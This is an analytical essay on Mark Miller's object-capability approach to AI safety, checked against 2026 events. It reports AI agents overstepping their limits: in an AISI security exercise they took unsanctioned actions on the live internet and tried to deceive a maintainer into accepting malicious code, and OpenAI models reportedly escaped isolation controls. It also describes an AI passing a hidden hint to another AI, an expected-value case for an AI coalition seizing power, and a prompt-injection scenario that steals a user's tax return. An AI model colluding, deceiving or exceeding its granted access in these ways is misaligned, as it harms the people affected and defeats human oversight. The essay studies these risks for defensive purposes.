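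For more than seventy of those years, the Constitution protected slavery. Its checks and balances restrained the people who shared power but did little for those who had none. The main dispute is whether humans would be included in such a bargain among AIs.

Miller had already described how to manage a single untrusted agent. *The Elements of Decision Alignment* (Miller and Tulloh, 2016) treated programs, companies and societies as networks in which principals make requests that agents are supposed to fulfil. Their earlier essay "Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries" compared institutions to the interfaces that let parts of a program cooperate without knowing each other's details. The 2016 paper listed six techniques that principals use, which the table applies to a company that asks an AI agent to pay its suppliers.

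| Technique | Between people | With the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Language | The company says which invoices are due and when to ask a human |
| Rights | Law and contracts | The agent can spend only this month's budget, and only on approved suppliers |
| Incentives | Prices and pay | Training rewards correct payments, not the number of payments |
| Static inspection | Accounting controls | Engineers examine and test the agent before it starts |
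| Monitoring and feedback | Reviews and complaints | An auditor compares payments with deliveries |
| Trust and reputation | Trademarks | The company chooses a developer whose earlier agents behaved well |

The techniques work best in combination. Suppose the agent earns a reward for each invoice it clears, so it can gain by paying forged invoices at the company's expense. Paying bills in a foolish order would also harm the company, but the agent wouldn't gain from it. Miller and Tulloh advise concentrating on actions that both harm the principal and benefit the agent. Rewards alone may not remove the temptation at a reasonable cost. Restricting payments to approved suppliers removes much of it, and the company doesn't have to work out the smallest possible set of permissions. A rule against paying the same invoice twice would remove more.

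Barings Bank let Nick Leeson both make trades and settle the accounts for them, and his hidden losses ruined the bank in 1995.

The scheme works less well when the principal does not know the agent's goals. An employee's temptations are fairly easy to guess, but a neural network may have picked up goals in training that nobody intended and that engineers cannot yet reliably identify. Peterson and colleagues wrote that the combined approach is independent of the agent's intelligence. That may be true of a permission the agent cannot get around, but not of an auditor whom a clever agent can fool.

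Since then Miller has worked on one part of this problem, which he calls alignment "in the small". Even a secure system fails if its user clicks "approve" without understanding what will happen. Foresight's Norm Hardy Prize, named after the man who coined the term "confused deputy", rewards work that helps people understand what they authorize. The institute's Intelligent Cooperation program, which Duettmann directs, has held seminars and workshops on the wider agenda.

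### AIs that cooperate too well

Checks and balances fail if the parties who should check each other make a deal. Peter McCluskey raised this issue in "Cooperation with and between AGI's" (Bayesian Investor, 2022), one of the few direct replies to the book. He called the book "very optimistic about AI's being cooperative" and discussed it alongside Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022). Yudkowsky argued there that sufficiently intelligent AIs could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and that humans could not take part.

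In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each player does better to defect, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, each can be written to cooperate when it proves that the other will cooperate with it. Mathematicians have shown that two such programs do cooperate. People cannot inspect each other's minds in this way, and the programmer George Hotz doubted that real AIs could either. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he predicted that they would remain inscrutable and would defect.

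Miller and his co-authors accept much of the worry. *Welcome New Players* warns that AIs might "out-cooperate" humans by making binding commitments. A passage that probably dates from after 2022 describes an experiment in which Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave an AI negative inside information about Microsoft. They told the AI not to disclose the information but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hint and changed its investment advice. Object capabilities would not have prevented this, because the AI used a channel it had permission to use.

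One reply is to make collusion harder. In "Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion" (2022), Drexler suggested that people use systems with different training and competing roles, and limit what those systems can remember or say to each other. Miller's 2024 talk similarly called for many kinds of "mind architectures", each a small minority. Having many agents is not enough, because a million agents running on one company's model may be much closer to one party than to a million.

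The other reply, made in *Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of Foresight Institute's book, is that the arrangements must offer future intelligences more than they could expect from overthrowing those arrangements. This can be a demanding condition. Suppose an AI that tried to seize all the world's resources would lose everything it had if it failed. An AI that owns 1% of those resources and has a 0.1% chance of success does better to keep the peace. A coalition of AIs that owns 60% and has a 90% chance does better to fight, unless peaceful trade would increase its holdings by at least half. The book predicts immense gains from trade. It might be right, but the gains would have to come from trade with the humans whom the coalition could otherwise dispossess.

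### A shield of watchers

Voluntary cooperation also requires that nobody be able to destroy everyone else. Miller thinks cryptography and well-built software can give defenders a lasting advantage. He is less sure about the physical world, where a small laboratory might make a plague or a nanotechnology weapon. Bostrom argued more generally in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that if some technology makes mass destruction easy, a world with many independent powers may not survive it.

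Peterson and colleagues proposed an "active shield", an idea from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). A worldwide network of automatic monitors would look for weapons and physically stop them. The monitors would also watch each other and act against any that malfunctioned. They would reveal nothing to humans unless they detected a danger defined in advance. The closest precedent the paper gives is ThinThread, a surveillance program at the US National Security Agency that kept personal data encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled it shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

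The shield would maintain "an effective monopoly of force", in the words of the 2017 paper, which is awkward in a case against singletons. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a set of global norms with effective means of enforcing them, so the shield would probably count as one. Miller can answer that it would have no ambitions of its own and that no single party would command it. Still, somebody must write its rules and decide how many monitors have to agree before it uses force. If three out of five are enough, an attacker who corrupts three controls the shield, but if all five must agree, an attacker can disable it by corrupting one.

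There is also no safe way to switch on a single ruling AI. Engineers could probably simulate such a system long before anyone could build it, which would give rivals time to agree on a design and deploy it together, but would also give each of them time to prepare a surprise attack. "We see no simple answer to this challenge," Miller and his co-authors wrote. In *Iterate the Game*, they ask whether prescribing architectures for the future repeats the planners' mistake, and answer that doing nothing would also leave later generations with a game they had not chosen.

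### People with nothing to sell

Miller and his co-authors concede more openly than most advocates of markets that even a peaceful civilization of AIs might have little use for people. They wrote in 2017 that civilization serves human preferences only while humans have something to offer in exchange, and that advanced AI could make human skills almost worthless.

The book is more hopeful, noting that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by specializing and trading, which economists call comparative advantage. This is true, but the gain may be very small. If an AI can translate a page for one cent, nobody will pay a human translator much more than that. A person who translates 20 pages a day would earn about 20 cents. Both sides would still benefit from the trade, but the translator could not live on that income.

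The 2017 paper therefore relies on capital. If the economy grows extremely fast, even a modest investment could support its owner. To give everyone such an investment, the paper takes up Drexler's 1986 proposal for an "Inheritance Day", when every living person would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Nobody would have to give up property they already own. People could trade some of their share at once, while a trust released the rest gradually to protect them from early mistakes. The investor Jaan Tallinn has calculated that a single galaxy would provide about 50 star systems per person.

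Miller and his co-authors admitted that they did not know how to define an equal share. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is another obstacle, because it bars countries from claiming territory in space. Enforcement is the larger difficulty, since a deed to a distant star is worth something today only if buyers expect the AIs that eventually get there to honor it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, governments have less reason to listen, and whoever holds economic power can rewrite the laws, including property law. *The Intelligence Curse* makes a similar case but denies that the outcome is inevitable. Neither is a reply to Miller, but both arguments apply especially to him because his case rests on the power to bargain. *Welcome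 New Players* itself blames human cruelty to animals on the lack of any framework for voluntary dealings between species. Animals own nothing that people feel bound to respect, and humans might not be much better off with an inheritance that exists only on paper.

Owning shares before the transition is still better than owning nothing. Inheritance Day could help people keep their influence if governments set it up while they still need their citizens, but it cannot restore influence already lost.

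### Open models or a treaty

By 2024 Miller was arguing against attempts to keep dangerous knowledge secret. He said in the Foresight Institute talk that anyone could already run open-source AI models outside their developers' controls, so secrecy would help only briefly. He urged AI researchers to imitate the cypherpunks, the programmers who spread strong encryption in the 1990s until governments had to accept it. The analogy works well for software that protects people but is much less reassuring for a model that could help someone design a plague, because encryption gave defenders the advantage and there is no assurance that they would have it in biology.

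Miller and Yudkowsky argued over the alternatives in a four-hour debate released by September 2025. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty to ban anyone from building superintelligence, while Miller argued that a pause would make a singleton more likely. A pause could have that effect if most developers obeyed the treaty and one secret project did not. A treaty strict enough to prevent this would need the threat of force. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, which is close to the first strike that Miller fears. Miller's plan needs no such treaty for AI, but it does need the shield, which all the great powers would have to agree to switch on together.

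## Secure computers as the first defence against AI: claims of 2017 and the record to 2026

The shield of watchers and voluntary dealings between AIs would both run on computers, and an AI that could break into those computers could ignore the rules. Peterson and colleagues therefore treated computer security as a precondition of AI safety. They argued that confining the first advanced AI would not be enough, because knowledge of how to build one would spread and somebody else would release theirs. After that, an AI would be bound only by limits that other systems could enforce.

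They made five claims about security in 2017:

- Engineers have known most of the techniques for building secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s.
- Software that finds new flaws by itself will probably arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI, their term for AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task), and today's systems will not survive it.
- A formally secure system stays secure however intelligent the attacker is.
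- The obstacle is adoption, and secure systems might overcome it by growing inside insecure ones.
- People are probably not gullible enough for a confined AI to talk them into releasing it.

Peterson and colleagues claimed that old techniques would be adequate, "with a few exceptions" they did not list, if society could rebuild its computers from the beginning. AI agents have since become another exception, one that few people had in mind in 2017, because they may follow instructions in any text they read.

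### Machines that find flaws

Governments and criminals used to collect flaws and save them for a later attack. Peterson and colleagues expected attackers to build attack software that could find unknown flaws while in contact with the target. Small projects, which had been safe because attackers preferred bigger targets, would then lose that protection.

AI has made software flaws easier to find. The public CVE catalogue of these flaws gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026).

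The collapse that Peterson and colleagues feared has not happened, though the rise in exploited flaws is serious. Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, against 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting published flaws, not to a flood of previously unknown ones. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported one researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. These figures include only attacks that somebody noticed, and many of the flaws are still new.

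The 2017 scenario gave little attention to defenders, who can run the same search for flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger but only 15 fixes.

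The ledger makes the backlog look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that it covers only open-source software, so it omits the flaws that companies like Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. It also contains duplicates and reports that Anthropic later withdrew. But open-source maintainers do have a problem. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its rewards for reported flaws in February 2026 because AI-generated reports of invented flaws were exhausting its reviewers. Later reports were much better, but there were many of them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, described them as easy to generate, hard to process and rarely accompanied by a fix. Each takes hours or days to assess, though the repair is usually quick. Assessing the 7,349 findings that Anthropic has made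 public would take one person about 16 years at half a working day each.

This supports Miller's case for changing how programs hold authority. Under least authority, an unrepaired flaw exposes only what the faulty part could reach, so a long repair queue is less dangerous. Nobody has yet measured how much least authority would have reduced the danger from the flaws of 2026.

### What a proof covers

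The third claim rests mainly on seL4, a microkernel that is itself a capability system. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and which can communicate with each other. seL4's developers produced a formal, computer-checked proof of its security, and it withstood an attack by a team of professional testers. Peterson and colleagues called it their best example of a kernel that seems to be secure.

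Their reasoning is sound within its limits. In chess, a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, however skilled the player, because the rules only let it move diagonally. Similarly, if a proof establishes that no sequence of inputs can make a kernel give one program access to another's memory, even a cleverer attacker cannot find such a sequence.

But the player could still pick up the bishop and put it on a black square. The proof likewise assumes that the chip behaves as specified, and a manufacturer might have built in a secret way past the protection. Peterson and colleagues thought the US National Security Agency had probably already ordered chip makers to do this. They inferred this from the agency's known demands on software companies and offered no direct evidence about chips.

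Their remedy was an open processor design, with its own proof, running on reprogrammable chips. Each chip would have a randomly chosen layout, so that a saboteur could not know in advance which part to corrupt. They called this processor "hopelessly unadoptable" and estimated that it would be at least ten times slower than an ordinary chip. Ethereum, which gets trustworthy results by having many machines repeat each computation, would be at least ten thousand times slower than the secure processor. A computation that takes an ordinary chip one second would therefore take Ethereum more than a day.

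A proof of the kernel also does not cover the programs that run on it. Peterson and colleagues give the example of the theft from The DAO, which exploited a mistake in the fund's program while Ethereum itself worked correctly. Most of the Ethereum community then adopted a new version of the system that reversed the theft. Peterson and colleagues disliked this precedent because it meant that people could overrule the code afterwards. The plan to govern AIs by rules in software has the same weakness, since anyone who can persuade enough participants can change the rules.

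The events of 2026 hardly test the claim about formal proofs of security. According to *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026), OpenAI reported in August that models in its research tests had defeated the controls meant to isolate them and reached other organizations' systems. This supports the warning that ordinary isolation will fail. It would count against the claim about proofs only if somebody had proved those controls correct, which is seldom done for commercial isolation software.

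### Agents with more authority than they needed

An agent can also do harm without defeating any control. On 28 July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems during a security exercise. The agents were supposed to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but according to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

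None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. AISI had left the internet open so the agents could download tools and work under realistic conditions, and it had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. An agent that needed a few tools had authority to contact almost anyone. If it had been given references only to particular download sites, it could have fetched the tools but not reached the open-source project. AISI already restricted network access in its other evaluations and is now building similar controls for this kind of exercise. It concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", a point Miller has long made about ordinary programs.

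The incident does not show how often agents behave like this in normal use. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within its limits, and AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real. Narrower access would not prevent every such case, because an agent whose job is to contribute code to open-source projects needs the access that this agent misused.

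### Growing secure systems inside insecure ones

Peterson and colleagues did not expect good security to spread on its merits. A young company can copy everyone else's practices and leave attackers to bigger targets. By the time it becomes a target, it can afford to manage the damage without fixing the cause. They thought that a security mechanism costing even 3% more than an insecure one was very unlikely to be widely adopted. They also predicted that a major breach would make companies rely even more on familiar methods, because they would not want to experiment in an emergency.

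They proposed a "genetic takeover", a term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's work on the origin of life. A new system grows inside the old one without competing with it, and replaces the old one only after becoming widespread, as personal computers did with mainframes. They also compared their approach to earthquake codes, which require owners to strengthen a building when they are already renovating it. They wrote that the most urgent place to start was the software of the US electric grid.

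Nine years later, capability systems are still hard to deploy. In *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues*, Danny O'Brien, writing as hiblick (2026), recalled security experts who told him that capabilities were the real solution but admitted that deploying them was nearly impossible. O'Brien left the Electronic Frontier Foundation in 2021 to find money and attention for the idea, so he has reason to look for progress. He found some in CHERI, which builds capabilities into processors, in Google's operating system Fuchsia and in Cloudflare's platform for running customers' code, but he still described areas of capability security in today's infrastructure as "few and far between". AISI's advice to organizations after its incident was mostly standard security practice, much as Peterson and colleagues would have predicted, although an organization that has to protect itself this year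 can't realistically wait for systems to be rebuilt on new foundations.

AI agents may offer a better opening for a takeover by secure systems, because companies are only now building the software that connects agents to files, mail and payments. The Endo project is trying to use this opening, and describes Miller's work as the "philosophical and technical core" of its technology. Its prototype Endo Familiar, from April 2026, uses Hardened JavaScript to control what an AI agent can access.

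In the demonstration, the agent starts with one reference. It then receives a reference to a folder and can work there, but it cannot open another folder just by knowing its name. The demonstration next introduces a read-only version of the same folder. In an object-capability system, this can be a forwarder that passes on read requests and offers no way to write. An agent that already holds a full reference keeps it when given the read-only version. To limit an agent to reading, the user must either revoke its full reference or give the read-only one to an agent that never had the full one.

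Endo Familiar demonstrates, in working software, that a person can give an AI agent authority one piece at a time. It does not measure how well such an agent resists attack, how much useful work it can still do, or how often users grant more authority than they should. To measure these, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks with and without these limits, include hostile text in what the agents read, and count both the damage and the finished tasks.

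Large companies are also restricting their agents' environments. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) describes Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which has access to live cloud systems. After a year of use, its engineers assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, with or without hostile text to mislead it. They moved control into the software around the model because an agent may bypass any control that it can inspect or influence. Miller starts from the same assumption about programs. Limiting privileges has been standard advice in computer security since the 1970s, so the similarity is not evidence that Microsoft got the idea from him.

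Bhushan, who designs authorization systems for companies, wants authority to narrow each time one agent hands work to another. He would also keep long-lived passwords away from the model and have a trusted gateway supply temporary ones. These proposals are close to Miller's, but Bhushan would also have a policy system check eight things before each action, including the person, the agent, the task and the chain of delegation. Such lists can lead to conditions like Hardy's, with its fourteen "ands" and "ors". However, a company may need to know afterwards who authorized a payment and why, and a bare reference does not record that.

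In the economic half of his early work, Miller proposed auctions among programs with Drexler in 1988. "Virtual Agent Economies" (2025), by Nenad Tomasev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also considers auctions, as a way to divide resources among AI agents. The resemblance alone does not show that the later work draws on the earlier, because auctions are a common tool in economics and computing.

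### A deputy misled by text

Language models can follow instructions in a stranger's text as if they came from the user. Exploiting this is called prompt injection, which hiblick compares to the tricks con artists play on people. It is also a new form of Hardy's confused deputy.

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email, open the user's tax folder and send messages. A stranger emails the assistant, telling it to send back the latest tax return. If the assistant obeys, it makes the same mistake as Hardy's compiler, but the capability remedy would not prevent it. The remedy worked for the compiler because the customer had no reference to the billing file to hand over. The stranger doesn't need to hand over a reference, because the assistant already holds every reference needed for the theft.

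Least authority still helps if the task is narrow. An assistant that only sorts email needs neither the tax folder nor a way to send messages, so the stranger's instruction achieves nothing. An assistant that answers questions about taxes needs both, but its developer could divide the work between two agents. One would read the email and pass only a date and an amount to the other, which could open the folder. A stranger could then supply a false amount but not a new instruction. However, the assistant could no longer handle requests that its developer did not foresee, and handling such requests is much of the reason for using a language model.

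O'Brien calls capability security "a necessary ingredient" that "won't be sufficient". It is clearly not sufficient, but its necessity is harder to establish, because ordinary sandboxes and network controls can also limit what a misled agent can do. The stronger argument for capabilities is that they make narrow grants easy enough to use routinely.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

A group of agents may be able to do something that none could do alone, even if each has only the authority it needs. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this in a simple model. The paper uses "capability" to mean an ability, such as searching a database, rather than a reference.

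The model consists of a set of abilities and rules for combining them. To find out what a system can do, an analyst starts with the abilities it has, adds the result of every rule whose conditions are all met, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Suppose one agent can read customer records, another can post on a public website, and a rule combines these two abilities into the ability to publish the records. Neither agent alone meets both conditions, so testing each separately would miss the forbidden result that they can produce together.

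Spera mentioned a provisional patent on the methods and acknowledged that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed two or more abilities at once. This figure does not measure how often abilities combine dangerously. The calculation is quick for a known set of agents and rules, but writing down all the rules is hard in practice, because agents that can talk to each other and use general tools may combine their abilities in ways that nobody listed.

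Miller has a partial reply in his definition of authority, which already includes what a program can cause through others. Two agents with no chain of references between them cannot combine what they can do. In AISI's tests, the agents were in separate runs, but the open internet connected them. One left public offers of collaboration, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Cutting that connection would have kept them apart. But isolation cannot be the general answer, because a civilization of cooperating AIs depends on agents being able to find and deal with each other.

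### People who grant too much

Bostrom had warned that a superintelligence on a secure, isolated computer might still persuade its handlers to release it. Peterson and colleagues replied that "this degree of human gullibility does not seem plausible to us", though they could not rule it out and suggested experiments. Yudkowsky had tried something similar in 2002. He played a confined AI in text conversations with two people who were confident that they would not release it, and both released it. He kept the conversations secret, so the result is hard to interpret.

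The maintainer's refusal of the malicious code in 2026 supports the argument of Peterson and colleagues, but it is a single case. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent can also approach many people, and it needs only one of them to agree.

People may not need much persuading to give agents access. AISI gave its agents internet access because it was useful and had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models. Microsoft reserves human approval for irreversible, high-consequence actions, but its engineers observed that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes a minute to consider, its supervisor spends more than three hours a day on them. Many supervisors will start approving requests without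 reading them, or will grant the agent permanent access. CapDesk avoided most permission requests by treating the user's choice of a file as permission to use it. That is harder with an AI agent, because people want it to choose the files for them.
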